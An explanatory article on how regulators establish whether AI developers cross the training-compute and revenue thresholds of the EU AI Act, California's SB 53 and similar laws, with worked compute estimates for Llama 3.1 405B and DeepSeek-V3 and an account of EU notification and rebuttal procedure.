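# How regulators establish whether a developer meets an AI statute's compute or revenue thresholds

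## What has to be proved before an AI statute applies

Several governments have passed laws on advanced artificial intelligence that apply to only some of the companies building it. Under the European Union's AI Act, the heaviest duties on general-purpose models fall on providers whose models took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations to train. California, New York and Illinois regulate developers of models above 10^26 operations, and add duties for those with more than $500 million in annual revenue. South Korea uses compute, revenue and user numbers. Before an official can enforce any of these duties, someone has to establish that the company meets the relevant threshold. A threshold fact is a fact that settles this, such as the amount of computation used to train a model or a company's revenue last year.

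Regulations often use numerical thresholds. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), written by a working group at Governor Gavin Newsom's request, gives two American examples. A business with less than $500,000 in annual gross revenue is exempt from certain federal record-keeping rules, and the Federal Reserve supervises banks more closely if they have $250 billion or more in assets. Companies already record revenue and assets in their accounts. Training compute has no comparable record outside the developer, and few people other than the developer's engineers know the figure.

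### Why lawmakers count computation

A modern AI model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters, which computers adjust repeatedly as they process the training data. Each adjustment takes arithmetic, mostly additions and multiplications, which engineers count in floating-point operations, or FLOP. Training compute is the total number of these operations used to train a model, counted according to the law in question.

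Lawmakers care about total training compute because it gives a rough advance indication of what a model will be able to do. Heim and Koessler (2024) argue in *Training Compute Thresholds* that more training compute tends to go with lower loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts its data. Lower loss tends to go with greater capability, and greater capability tends to go with greater risk, because people can misuse a stronger model for worse ends and will rely on it for more. Each of these relationships is loose, so compute is "a very crude proxy" for risk. Heim and Koessler defend it as an easy first filter for picking out models that deserve a closer look, and would base the precautions a developer must take on tests of the model itself.

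The main practical advantage of a compute threshold is timing. A developer about to spend millions on a training run budgets the compute, so it has a fair idea of the total before the run begins. Benchmark scores require a trained model, and user numbers are available only after release. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* calls this timing "determination time" and concludes that a government can hardly demand good practice in handling training data from a developer that learns only after release that the law covers it.

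Compute is also harder to game than a benchmark score. Heim and Koessler note that a developer might tune a model to score just under a benchmark's limit with little loss. Using less compute with the same methods generally produces a weaker model.

Critics of compute thresholds also have a good case. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, cite o1-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024 that could outperform many larger models at mathematics and coding but almost certainly took fewer than 10^26 operations to train. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) acknowledges that compute and cost can track risk poorly, but argues that they may be the only workable proxies until government agencies can evaluate AI systems well themselves. That is a sound reason to start with compute, but a weaker one for leaving a particular number in place for years.

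### Totals, rates and the size of the numbers

FLOP is the total number of floating-point operations, while FLOP/s is the number performed per second. Even specialists mix them up. Ball and Ramakrishnan describe a 10^26 training threshold in operations "per second", and so does the bill analysis in the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025). Read literally, that threshold would measure a computer's speed rather than the amount of computation used to train a model.

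Governments sometimes regulate computing speed. US Executive Order 14110, which President Biden issued in 2023 and a later administration rescinded, set a threshold of 10^26 total operations for models and a separate speed threshold for computing clusters. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) gives the cluster threshold as 10^20 operations per second, combined with fast networking. A cluster running continuously at that speed would perform 10^26 operations in a little under twelve days.

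A single chip gives a better feel for the scale. Heim and Koessler calculate that one Nvidia A100, a processor made for AI work, performs about 1.9 × 10^20 FLOP if it runs at peak speed for a week. At that pace it would need roughly:

- ten years to reach 10^23 FLOP
- a thousand years to reach 10^25 FLOP
- ten thousand years to reach 10^26 FLOP

Developers reach these totals in months by running thousands of chips at once. In practice, chips run well below their peak speed, so a training run needs more of them than this arithmetic implies. Heim and Koessler estimate that renting the chips costs about $7 million for 10^25 operations and $70 million for 10^26, assuming optimistic 2024 prices and excluding staff and earlier experiments.

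The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set 10^23 FLOP as an indicative test of whether a model that generates language, or images or video from text, is a general-purpose AI model. At 10^25 FLOP, the AI Act presumes that the model belongs to its top class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. The three American state laws start at 10^26 FLOP, where they classify a model as a frontier model.

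### Why revenue comes in

A high compute threshold already exempts most small firms, because they cannot afford that much compute. CSET, a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, lists this as an advantage of regulating by compute. But Heim and Koessler cite research finding that the compute a dollar buys doubles about every two years, so a fixed threshold will gradually cover developers with smaller budgets.

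A revenue threshold addresses that worry directly. California's act, SB 53, has two tiers. A frontier developer is a person who has trained, or begun training, a frontier model. A large frontier developer is one that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in gross revenue in the preceding calendar year. According to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, every frontier developer must publish a short report when it releases a model and tell the state about serious safety incidents, but only large ones must also publish a full account of how they manage catastrophic risk. An earlier version of the bill set the threshold at $100 million, and legislators raised it in response to opponents' concerns.

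Revenue does not measure how dangerous a model is. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* opposed generic tests of company size for that reason, citing the Chinese company DeepSeek as a small organisation that built an influential model. Such tests can also cover a huge company from another industry that is only experimenting with AI. SB 53 avoids this second problem because its revenue test applies only to companies that have a frontier model. The first problem remains in a milder form, since a small developer with a very powerful model has only the lighter set of duties. Ball and Ramakrishnan would instead measure a company by its spending on AI research and development, and offer $1 billion a year as an illustrative figure. A start-up with rich investors and few customers could count as large by that measure despite its low revenue.

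### Four questions behind every threshold

Two laws can set the same numerical threshold and still cover different companies, depending on what counts towards it, the date used to decide whether a company meets it, who has to report or prove this, and what happens when someone gets it wrong.

A model's compute total depends on which operations are counted. Developers often train a model partly on synthetic data, meaning material that another model generated. If a provider generates 100 samples privately and keeps the best ten, the European Commission expects it to count the computation behind all 100. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the large initial run, and not the later stages that refine the model. Suppose pre-training took 9 × 10^24 operations and the later stages added 15 percent. The model would be under the European threshold of 10^25 if only pre-training counted,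 but including the later stages would put it over, at about 1.04 × 10^25. Ball and Ramakrishnan also ask whether a developer should count work twice when a run crashes and has to restart from an earlier point. They warn that states with identical thresholds may settle such questions differently, so that a model is covered in one state and exempt in another.

Regulators must also determine whose revenue to count. The California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes the revenue of a developer's affiliates, and defines an affiliate as a person controlling, controlled by, or under common control with another, directly or through intermediaries. A laboratory that earns $20 million is therefore a large frontier developer if it has trained a frontier model and its parent earns $5 billion. The rule also prevents a business from avoiding the threshold by splitting into several companies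 that each stay under it.

The date matters because compute and revenue both change over time. Compute only accumulates, and in Europe the duty to notify can arise before training starts, once the provider can foresee that the model will cross 10^25. California's definition of a frontier developer also counts computing power a developer "intends to use". Revenue, however, is measured over the previous calendar year. A frontier developer that took in $400 million in 2025 and $700 million in 2026 does not become a large one until January 2027, however fast it was growing in the summer of 2026.

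The laws also differ in who has to establish that a developer is covered. In the EU, the provider must notify the Commission that its model meets the threshold. In California, developers classify themselves, and the state has to prove coverage in court if it disagrees. New York and Illinois have developers register. Europe's rule is a presumption, so a model that meets the threshold is treated as one of the most advanced unless the provider shows otherwise. A provider can admit to 2 × 10^25 operations and still argue that its model falls short of the most advanced ones, but the European Commission places the burden of producing evidence for that claim on the provider.

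Errors range from honest imprecision to concealment. The European Commission accepts an estimate that the provider judges accurate to within 30 percent, so an honest report of 9 × 10^24 could correspond to a true figure of 1.17 × 10^25, which is above the threshold. If a provider fails to make a required notification, the Commission can designate the model, which means formally deciding that it belongs to the regulated class. The duties then apply from the moment the model met the condition, so failing to notify doesn't delay them. Since August 2026, the Commission has also been able to fine providers up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. In California, the maximum civil penalty under SB 53 is $1 million, which legislators reduced from $10 million during the bill's passage.

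### The circular problem

A regulator's strongest powers often reach only the developers that a law covers, yet the regulator may need those powers to learn which developers these are. A company that wrongly concludes its model stayed below 10^26 operations won't publish a report under SB 53 or tell the state about safety incidents, so officials have nothing to check. An employee who reports a miscount gets the act's whistleblower protections only if the count really was wrong, because they cover only employees of frontier developers. Otherwise, the employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects anyone with reasonable cause to believe an employer broke a statute.

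*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* cites an earlier AI policy in New York that let companies decide for themselves whether they were in scope. The result was widespread "null compliance," in which companies filed nothing and outsiders could not tell whether they were exempt or breaking the rules.

The EU's two tiers reduce this problem because the European Commission can request information from the provider of any general-purpose AI model, even one far below the upper tier. The Commission can therefore ask a company that admits to 10^24 operations whether the true figure was 10^25. The problem remains only for companies that deny having a general-purpose model at all, which would be hard for the maker of a leading chatbot to do.

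Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, observes that governments know mainly what AI companies have chosen to tell them, and proposes a confidential national register. Developers of the most advanced models would have to disclose their training compute, data and test results before selling in the country, with penalties for fraud or omission. Commercial buyers would also face penalties if they failed to check that a model was registered, much as employers must check that a new recruit may legally work. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* also supports registration above a threshold, on the ground that it places little burden on developers and helps officials see what is happening in the field. Involving buyers is clever because they have a reason to check, but a buyer who finds no entry for a model still has to know whether the model was big enough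 to need one.

Evidence of a developer's compute or revenue can come from several sources. The developer's own statement is the easiest to obtain and often the only one available early. Internal records such as compute budgets and training logs are the best evidence of compute, but they stay inside the company unless someone has the power to demand them. Financial accounts are the best evidence of revenue but help little with compute. Companies that rent out chips can confirm how much compute a customer used without seeing the model's design or data, as Heim and Koessler point out, but they can't do this for a developer that uses its own data centres. Employees may know the true figures and be willing to report them. Outside researchers can estimate compute from a model's size and the quantity of its training data if the developer has published both. Sworn testimony can test any of this evidence,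 but it usually comes late, after an official has become suspicious enough to open a case.

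## Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3: counting a model's training compute

There are two common ways to estimate a model's training compute. An architecture-based estimate uses the size of the model and the amount of data it processed in training. A hardware-based estimate uses the number of chips, how long they ran and how fast they worked. Few developers publish enough for an outsider to do either calculation, but Meta did for Llama 3.1 405B, the largest model in a family it released in July 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek did for DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. Anyone can repeat the calculations for these two models and see which inputs rest only on the developer's word.

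### Llama 3.1 405B, counted from the model

Language models process text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) gives the model's size as 405 billion parameters and its training data as 15.6 trillion tokens. The usual formula is:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

For Llama, that means:

6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

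Meta reports the same total.

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. The computer first runs the token forward through the model to produce a prediction. Each parameter is used in one multiplication and one addition, so this forward pass takes two operations per parameter. The computer then compares the prediction with the token that actually came next and works backwards through the model's layers. At each layer, it calculates how the error depends on the layer's parameters, which determines how to adjust them, and how the error depends on the layer's inputs, which it uses to continue the calculation at the layer before. Each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds about four operations per parameter.

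Even this simple count depends on whether a multiplication and the addition that follows it count as one operation or two. Some measuring tools count one, because chips usually carry out the pair in a single instruction, according to *Estimating training compute of deep learning models*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that collects data on AI models. Epoch AI counts two, as chip makers normally do when they state peak speeds. A developer relying on a tool that counts one would halve its total. Llama would still be over the EU line at 1.9 × 10^25, but a model at 1.5 × 10^25 by Epoch AI's count would appear to be under it, at 7.5 × 10^24.

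The short formula also leaves out attention, the step in which the model relates the tokens in a passage to one another. Attention takes more computation per token as passages get longer. Erben, Negele, Heim and colleagues (2025) made a fuller count for Llama in *Training Compute Thresholds - Key Considerations for the EU AI Act*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre. They got 4.06 × 10^25 operations, about 7 percent more than the short formula gives. The difference is small because Meta trained mostly on passages of about 8,000 tokens and used passages of about 131,000 for only about 5 percent of the training. Nvidia, which offers Llama 3.1 405B as a speed test for its hardware, calculates that one 8,192-token passage takes 2.17 × 10^16 operations, 9 percent more per token than under the short formula.

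Meta's paper is also unclear about whether its count of 15.6 trillion pre-training tokens includes the long-passage training, which used about 800 billion. In one place it gives 15.6 trillion as the total, but in another it describes the long-passage training as coming after a stage of 15.6 trillion. If the long passages were extra, they add 1.9 × 10^24 operations, or 5 percent.

### The same model, counted from its chips

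The hardware-based formula is:

training compute = chips × seconds × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of peak speed that the chips achieve in practice. It falls well short of 100 percent because chips spend part of their time waiting for data from memory or for earlier calculations to finish. Erben and colleagues give 20 to 60 percent as the usual range for language models.

Meta's *Llama 3.1 8B*, a model card that covers the whole family, reports 30.84 million hours on Nvidia H100 chips for the 405-billion-parameter version. These are chip-hours, so they already combine the number of chips with the time they ran. Nvidia gives the H100's peak speed as 989 teraFLOP/s, or 989 trillion operations a second, for the 16-bit number format that Meta used. Meta measured utilisation of 38 to 43 percent, depending on how it arranged the chips. At 40 percent:

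30.84 million hours × 3,600 seconds × 989 × 10^12 × 0.40 ≈ 4.4 × 10^25 FLOP

That is 16 percent above the result of the short formula, and the gap probably has an ordinary explanation. Meta measured 400 teraFLOP/s per chip with 16,384 chips running together. At that speed, 3.8 × 10^25 operations take 26.3 million chip-hours, about 4.5 million fewer than the model card lists. Counting attention as Erben and colleagues did raises the total to 28.2 million. Lost time could account for most of the remaining difference. Meta recorded 466 interruptions in one 54-day stretch, and says only that more than 90 percent of the elapsed time was useful. A loss of 10 percent would bring the total to 31.3 million hours, slightly more than the card lists. Some of the hours may also belong to fine-tuning, since the card doesn't break them down by training stage.

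Using Meta's full range of utilisation, the hardware-based estimate runs from 4.2 to 4.7 × 10^25 operations. Both methods therefore put Llama at roughly four times the EU threshold and less than half the American one, so its legal position is the same under either. An official who knew only the chip-hours could not rule out that the model exceeded the American threshold, because chips running at full speed for all 30.84 million hours would have performed 1.1 × 10^26 operations. The official would also need to know that chips don't achieve in practice the 91 percent utilisation needed to reach that threshold. Across the usual range of 20 to 60 percent, the estimate runs from 2.2 to 6.6 × 10^25, which is still between the two thresholds.

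### DeepSeek-V3 and the parameters that do the work

Llama 3.1 405B is a dense model, meaning that every parameter takes part in processing every token. DeepSeek-V3 is a mixture-of-experts model. It contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token through only a few of them. DeepSeek (2024), in its *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, gives a total of 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token. Only the active ones cost operations, so the calculation is:

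6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion tokens ≈ 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

DeepSeek-V3's training compute is about a third of the EU threshold. Someone who mistakenly counted all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0 × 10^25, which is 18 times too high and well above the threshold. The mistake is easy to make because the annex to the European Commission's July 2025 guidelines defines the size term in the short formula as the total number of parameters, although it offers the formula only for dense models. The annex's general rule, which multiplies the number of passes through the model by the operations in each pass, gives the right answer for both dense and mixture-of-experts models. The AI Office's earlier draft, *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines*, was clearer because it specified the parameters active in each forward pass.

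DeepSeek reports 2.664 million chip-hours of pre-training on the H800, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. This total matches the report's figures of 180,000 chip-hours per trillion tokens and 14.8 trillion training tokens. It equals 54 days on DeepSeek's cluster of 2,048 chips.

The paper's main account of training costs gives no utilisation figure, but one can check the operation count by calculating the utilisation it implies. If the H800 has the same peak speed as the H100, the chips could have performed at most 9.5 × 10^24 operations in the reported training time. A count of 3.3 × 10^24 therefore implies about 35 percent utilisation, which is ordinary for a large training run.

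Number formats complicate this check. DeepSeek did much of its training with 8-bit numbers, which are less precise than 16-bit ones but faster to process. The H100's peak speed in that format is 1,979 teraFLOP/s, and DeepSeek's utilisation measured against that peak was only 17 percent. An official who had the chip-hours but not the model's size, and guessed 40 percent utilisation, would estimate 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP with the 16-bit peak and 7.6 × 10^24 with the 8-bit peak. Guessing 60 percent with the 8-bit peak would give 1.1 × 10^25, above the EU threshold. The architecture-based estimate is better for DeepSeek-V3.

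| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters active per token | 405 billion | 37 billion |
| Training tokens | 15.6 trillion | 14.8 trillion |
| Architecture-based estimate | 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP | 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP |
| Reported chip-hours | 30.84 million (all training) | 2.664 million (pre-training) |
| Utilisation, 16-bit peak | 38–43%, measured by Meta | about 35%, inferred |
| Above 10^25? | Yes | No |
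| Above 10^26? | No | No |

After pre-training, DeepSeek spent another 119,000 chip-hours teaching the model to handle longer texts and 5,000 on the final stages that turn it into an assistant. If the chips performed as many operations per hour in these stages as in pre-training, the total is about 3.4 × 10^24 operations.

The dispute over what DeepSeek-V3 cost is separate from the question of how much compute its training used. DeepSeek multiplied its 2.788 million total chip-hours by an assumed rent of $2 an hour to get $5.576 million. It stated that this excluded earlier research and experiments, so the figure does not estimate the full cost of developing the model. Doubling the assumed rent would double the dollar figure but not the number of operations. The earlier experiments also cost money, but the EU count leaves out experiments whose only contribution was what staff learned from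 them. Someone could therefore believe that DeepSeek spent many times $5.6 million and still accept 3.3 × 10^24 operations as the model's training compute.

### How much the agreement between methods proves

The two methods give compatible answers for both models, but they share some inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it would be if they were independent. To measure utilisation, engineers usually multiply the number of tokens the system processes each second by the operations each token requires, then divide by the chips' peak speed. Using that utilisation in the hardware formula means that both methods rely on the same operations-per-token figure. Comparing them therefore tests whether the reported tokens fit into the reported hours, but not whether the factor of 6 in the operations-per-token figure is correct.

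Still, the reported pre-training hours limit how much compute DeepSeek could have used. To reach the EU threshold of 10^25 operations in those hours, its chips would have had to run at 105 percent of their 16-bit peak speed, which is impossible, or at 53 percent of their 8-bit peak, about three times the rate the published figures imply. If the hours are right, the model was almost certainly below the threshold.

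But DeepSeek itself reported the chip-hours. Anyone can check the model's size because the company released its weights (the values of its parameters), but the weights don't show how many tokens or chip-hours were used in training. If a developer halved both numbers in its report, the calculated utilisation would be the same. The comparison also can't detect a training stage that the developer left out of both counts, or experiments it never mentioned.

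Erben and colleagues recommend comparing the two estimates as a first check, but acknowledge that this can't detect fraud. To verify the compute directly, the regulator or someone it trusts would need access to the hardware. Erben and colleagues also suggest estimating chip-hours from the energy used in training. For Llama, 30.84 million chip-hours at the H100's rated 700 watts comes to about 21.6 gigawatt-hours, before cooling and other overheads. An electricity company's meter readings would be independent evidence of that total, but Meta's published emissions figure is not, because it is calculated from the same chip-hours.

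For 23 models with enough published data, the study found that two honest estimates of training compute differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. Earlier work that it cites found differences of up to a factor of two when some inputs were guesses. The study would treat a gap of more than a factor of ten as evidence of non-compliance. That margin is a sensible basis for starting an accusation but far too loose to settle close cases. A developer with estimates of 9 × 10^24 and 5 × 10^25 would pass, although the first is below the EU threshold and the second is five times the threshold.

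### What the European Commission counts

Both worked examples mostly measure pre-training. For the EU, the provider must also decide which other work to count, and the Commission's guidelines define training compute in two ways. For a model outside the top class, it is only the compute that directly changes the model's parameters. To decide whether a model belongs in the top class, the provider adds up all the compute that contributed to its capabilities, including pre-training, later fine-tuning and generating private synthetic data. The guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can give a final interpretation, but the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

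The European Commission lists work that a provider may leave out of the cumulative total:

- generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible
- testing the model, including attacks meant to expose its weaknesses
- research, and failed attempts at making synthetic data, that only taught the staff something
- training the "parent" model in distillation, where one model learns from the outputs of another
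- training auxiliary models, such as reward models, which score a model's answers during later training
- repeating calculations to save memory

DeepSeek used one of its R1 reasoning models as a parent of DeepSeek-V3. Under these rules, the compute that trained R1 does not count toward V3's total, but the compute R1 used to write private training examples does. The technical report gives no separate figure for writing these examples, but the amount is very unlikely to matter. A model with 37 billion active parameters needs about 7.4 × 10^10 operations to generate a token. If R1 was that size, it would have had to write about 90 trillion tokens, six times the whole pre-training dataset, to push V3 over the threshold.

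Failed runs are harder to classify. If a developer abandons a training run and learns from it, the run looks like excluded research. If the developer saves a copy partway through and builds the released model from it, the compute behind that copy counts, because the Commission includes the compute used to produce any existing weights that go into a model. The annex doesn't mention ordinary crashes, but the general rule suggests leaving out work lost since the last saved copy, because it contributes nothing to the final model. Erben and colleagues would also ignore discarded branches of development.

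A combined model can cross the threshold even if none of its parts does. Suppose a provider separately trains two models with 6 × 10^24 operations each and averages their weights into a third. Under the Commission's rule, the third model counts as 1.2 × 10^25 operations, which is above the threshold. Erben and colleagues would count any shared starting point only once. If both models started from the same base, which took 5 × 10^24 operations, and each then received 10^24 of specialised training, the merged model would count as 7 × 10^24. For a mixture of experts assembled from existing models, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest model, though they admit that a developer could exploit this to hide compute.

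Under the rule on public data, a developer that generates a large synthetic dataset for its own use has to count the compute used to generate it, but apparently doesn't if it publishes the dataset, even though the resulting model is identical. A developer near the threshold could therefore lower its total by publishing data. The Commission's reason for the rule is that nobody can reliably tell public synthetic data from the rest of the internet.

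### Methods and margins

The Commission lets providers use either method, or any other that meets its standard of accuracy. But the hardware formula is hard to reconcile with the Commission's list of exclusions, because it counts a chip-hour the same way whether the chip was training the model, testing it or generating data that the developer later published. To separate these activities, a provider has to run them on different chips or at recorded times, or count operations from the model's architecture. Erben and colleagues make the same point. They prefer hardware-based measurement for regulation because it is simple and doesn't reveal a developer's design secrets, but advise against definitions that single out particular techniques.

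All operations count equally, whatever their numerical precision, so DeepSeek's 8-bit operations count the same as Meta's 16-bit ones, although they take less time and energy. Erben and colleagues support this rule because models trained with the same number of operations perform almost equally well in either format.

Under the Commission's 30 percent margin, an honest report between 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.43 × 10^25 could describe a model on either side of the 10^25 threshold. An honest report below that range means the model is under the threshold, and one above it means the model is over. Llama 3.1 405B and DeepSeek-V3 are both well outside the range. The provider must also document its method, assumptions and uncertainty, so an official can at least see the basis for a figure that favors the provider.

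Whether an estimate is accurate to within 30 percent depends heavily on the utilisation figure. The Commission's hardware examples assume 50 percent utilisation. Applying that assumption and the 16-bit peak to DeepSeek's pre-training hours gives 4.7 × 10^24 FLOP, which is 44 percent higher than the architecture-based estimate. A provider that recorded its actual utilisation would avoid this error, and Erben and colleagues expect any major developer to track its compute use carefully because compute is so expensive. The 30 percent margin makes more sense for estimates made before training, when a provider may already have to notify the Commission but can only predict its utilisation.

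### A model near 10^26 under a one-sentence rule

California's SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training in which a scoring system rewards the model's better answers) or other material modifications. A developer therefore can't stop counting when pre-training ends. The provision doesn't address synthetic data, merged models or abandoned runs, and it sets no method of calculation or margin of error.

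The choice of which computation to count doesn't affect whether Llama 3.1 405B or DeepSeek-V3 meets the threshold, because both are far below 10^26 operations. It would matter for a hypothetical model whose pre-training takes 8.5 × 10^25 operations by the short formula, if fine-tuning and reinforcement learning added 10^25 and the developer used another 8 × 10^24 to generate private synthetic data. The total would be 1.03 × 10^26, but leaving out either addition would put the model below the threshold.

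| What the developer counts | Total operations | Above 10^26? |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training only, short formula | 8.5 × 10^25 | No |
| Pre-training and later training, short formula | 9.5 × 10^25 | No |
| The same, adding 7% to pre-training for attention | 1.01 × 10^26 | Yes |
| Pre-training and later training, short formula, plus synthetic data | 1.03 × 10^26 | Yes |

California's wording rules out counting only pre-training, but it doesn't clearly choose among the other three ways of counting. The developer could defend 9.5 × 10^25 by pointing to a standard formula and a statute that doesn't mention synthetic data. The state could reply that attention is part of training by any ordinary meaning of the word. It would have the better argument there, since the formula is an approximation that leaves out attention operations the chips performed. It is less clear whether the computing power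 used to generate synthetic data counts, because a court might see that work as preparation for training.

Measurement error could also change the result. If the developer's count of 9.5 × 10^25 were 6 percent too low, the true total would be above the threshold. Under the Commission's 30 percent standard, a developer could report the same figure for a true total anywhere from about 6.7 × 10^25 to 1.24 × 10^26. SB 53 provides no such allowance, so a developer this close would be wise to keep a detailed record of its count or treat the model as covered.

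### Disagreement over a standard method

*Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, an industry submission in the German parliament's lobby register, said there is "no standardized methodology" for measuring training compute. It asked the Commission to support international work on a standard and, in the meantime, to accept robust estimates with an explanation. The final guidelines largely grant the second request, but two careful companies can still apply different methods to similar models and report totals that aren't comparable.

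The submission also argued that the Commission should drop the rule on synthetic data, because developers rarely use a whole synthetic dataset in the final training mix and can't isolate the compute behind the part they do use. The Commission kept the rule for private data. Discarded samples also count, so the developer doesn't need to trace which ones reached the final mix, but it still has to know which generation work belonged to which model.

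Erben and colleagues agree with industry that synthetic data should be left out of the count. A developer can reuse a dataset for many models, they argue, and a company that makes its own data shouldn't face a higher count than one that buys the same data. They concede that this conflicts with the AI Act, whose recitals list synthetic data generation among the activities that count. Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute based AI policies* argues instead that existing compute measures miss too much. Distillation, synthetic data and reward models all use compute to improve a model, and a strong parent model can give a smaller one more capability per training operation.

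Epoch AI is right that these omissions weaken compute as a measure of capability, but they matter less if the threshold is only a first filter. Counting the parent model's compute in full would also create problems, because every small model that learned from a very large one would have the large model's total counted toward its own. A provider using someone else's model as the parent might not know how much compute that model used.

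The *Issue Brief* from the Frontier Model Forum, an association of leading AI developers, gives guidance on measuring training compute. Erben and colleagues start from it but say it needs additions to cover the EU's cumulative total. They propose that providers calculate both estimates and report the harmonic mean, a kind of average that leans towards the lower number. For Llama, the harmonic mean of 3.8 and 4.4 × 10^25 is 4.07 × 10^25, which is almost exactly the detailed count, though with only one example the match may be luck. They would also let developers submit averages for a whole run instead of logs from each chip, because a cluster of 100,000 chips has a hardware failure about every half hour.

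### What outsiders can estimate

Outside estimates can be informative when developers release a model's weights. MIRI, a research institute that favours strict international limits on AI, estimates in *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement* that training took about 4 × 10^24 operations for DeepSeek-R1 and about 5 × 10^24 for OpenAI's gpt-oss-120B. The R1 figure is close to the total for V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 on. R1 and gpt-oss-120B both appear to be below the EU threshold. But if the estimate for gpt-oss-120B were too low by a factor of two, which is within the range of disagreement that Erben and colleagues describe, that model would be at the threshold.

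Training compute is much harder to count for closed models, because their developers usually keep the number of parameters, tokens and chip-hours secret. Erben and colleagues noted in 2025 that, of the companies making reasoning models, only DeepSeek had shared detailed information about its training methods or how it divided its compute. An outsider can sometimes find a report of how many chips a company used, but has to estimate the rest from industry norms.

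OpenAI's GPT-4, from 2023, shows how wide the resulting range is. The study repeats a report that training took about 25,000 A100 chips. Large runs usually last two to four months at 20 to 60 percent utilisation. With the Commission's rounded peak of 300 teraFLOP/s for the A100, these assumptions give a total between 8 × 10^24 and 4.7 × 10^25 FLOP. The highest estimate is about six times the lowest, and the EU threshold falls between them. A leaked training duration would narrow the range considerably, and a reliable utilisation figure would narrow it further.

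Newer models are trained on more chips, which can make it clearer whether they meet a threshold. Elon Musk's company xAI had a cluster of 100,000 H100s in July 2024. If a developer used every chip in a cluster of that size for a single run, the same assumptions and the 16-bit peak would give between 1.0 and 6.2 × 10^26 operations, and that whole range is at or above the American threshold. But outsiders rarely know whether a developer used every chip. If half the chips were doing other work, the low end falls to 5 × 10^25, and the developer may not have trained a frontier model.

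## The European Union: notification, rebuttal and designation under the AI Act

Outsiders can only estimate a closed model's training compute, but the EU's AI Act requires the developer to report it to the European Commission, often before training begins.

*Article 51* of the AI Act, published online by the European Commission, gives two ways for a model to enter the top class, general-purpose AI models with systemic risk. Either the model has "high impact capabilities", or the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act defines high-impact capabilities as those that match or exceed the capabilities of the most advanced models. A training plan doesn't show whether a model will have them, but Article 51 presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations does. The presumption would therefore apply to a company that trains a model with 1.2 × 10^25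 operations, a fifth more than the threshold, and offers it in Europe.

### When the provider has to notify

Under *Article 52*, published by the European Commission, the provider must notify the Commission without delay, and at most two weeks after the model meets the requirement "or it becomes known that it will be met". Developers normally know that a planned run will meet the requirement before it does, because they budget their compute in advance, according to *Recital 112*, a part of the Act's preamble reproduced by the Future of Life Institute.

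Under the European Commission's guidelines, a provider should estimate all the compute a model will use, including the later stages, before the large pre-training run starts. If a provider finishes its estimate on 1 February 2027 and the total is above the threshold of 10^25 operations, it has until 15 February to notify the Commission, perhaps months before it has a working model. A provider whose estimate is below the threshold should keep tracking actual and expected compute during training and after release. The Commission treats later development by the same provider as part of the same model. If a model goes on sale at 9 × 10^24 operations and its provider then adds 1.5 × 10^24 of further training, the total rises to 1.05 × 10^25 and the model crosses the threshold.

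Forecasts just under the threshold are harder to judge. Article 52 refers to what has become known, whereas the test in the guidelines is whether the provider can reasonably foresee that the model is reasonably likely to cross the threshold. A provider that forecasts 9.5 × 10^24 could end up above 1.2 × 10^25 and still be within the permitted 30 percent margin. Under the guidelines, it should monitor its compute rather than notify. But if its previous runs had all exceeded their budgets, the Commission could argue that the provider should have foreseen the result. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, propose that providers notify when they commit resources to pre-training, and ask for more clarity about what counts as reasonable certainty. Notifying at that point would make disputes easier to settle, because committing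 chips usually leaves a dated record.

Providers file notifications through EU SEND, a secure document system, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The notification should give the compute estimate to two significant figures, such as 1.2 × 10^25, and explain how the provider calculated it, including any approximations. With a 30 percent margin of error, the actual total in that example could be anywhere from 8.4 × 10^24 to 1.56 × 10^25, so the finished model might be under the threshold. Article 52 has no procedure for withdrawing a notification in that case.

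The notification duty began on 2 August 2025. Providers that were then training or planning a top-class model for later release had two weeks to notify. Providers of models already on the market have until 2 August 2027 to comply with the Act. Meta therefore has until then to comply for Llama 3.1 405B, although the model's training compute was roughly four times the threshold.

### Contesting the classification

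A provider may argue in its notification that its model, exceptionally, does not present systemic risks. Under the guidelines, it can argue either that the model is less capable than the most advanced models, or that it presents no systemic risk despite being as capable. The Commission will not accept safeguards as a reason to exclude a model, because it considers that a model with safeguards still poses risks that the provider must keep assessing and reducing.

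The company with the 1.2 × 10^25 model would probably argue that the model's capabilities fall short. The Commission considers how far a model exceeds the threshold, so this company has a better case than one with a model at 10^26. The Commission also compares the model with the most advanced models at the time of notification, rather than with a fixed level of capability, so an argument that fails one year could succeed two years later for a similar model if the leading models have improved enough.

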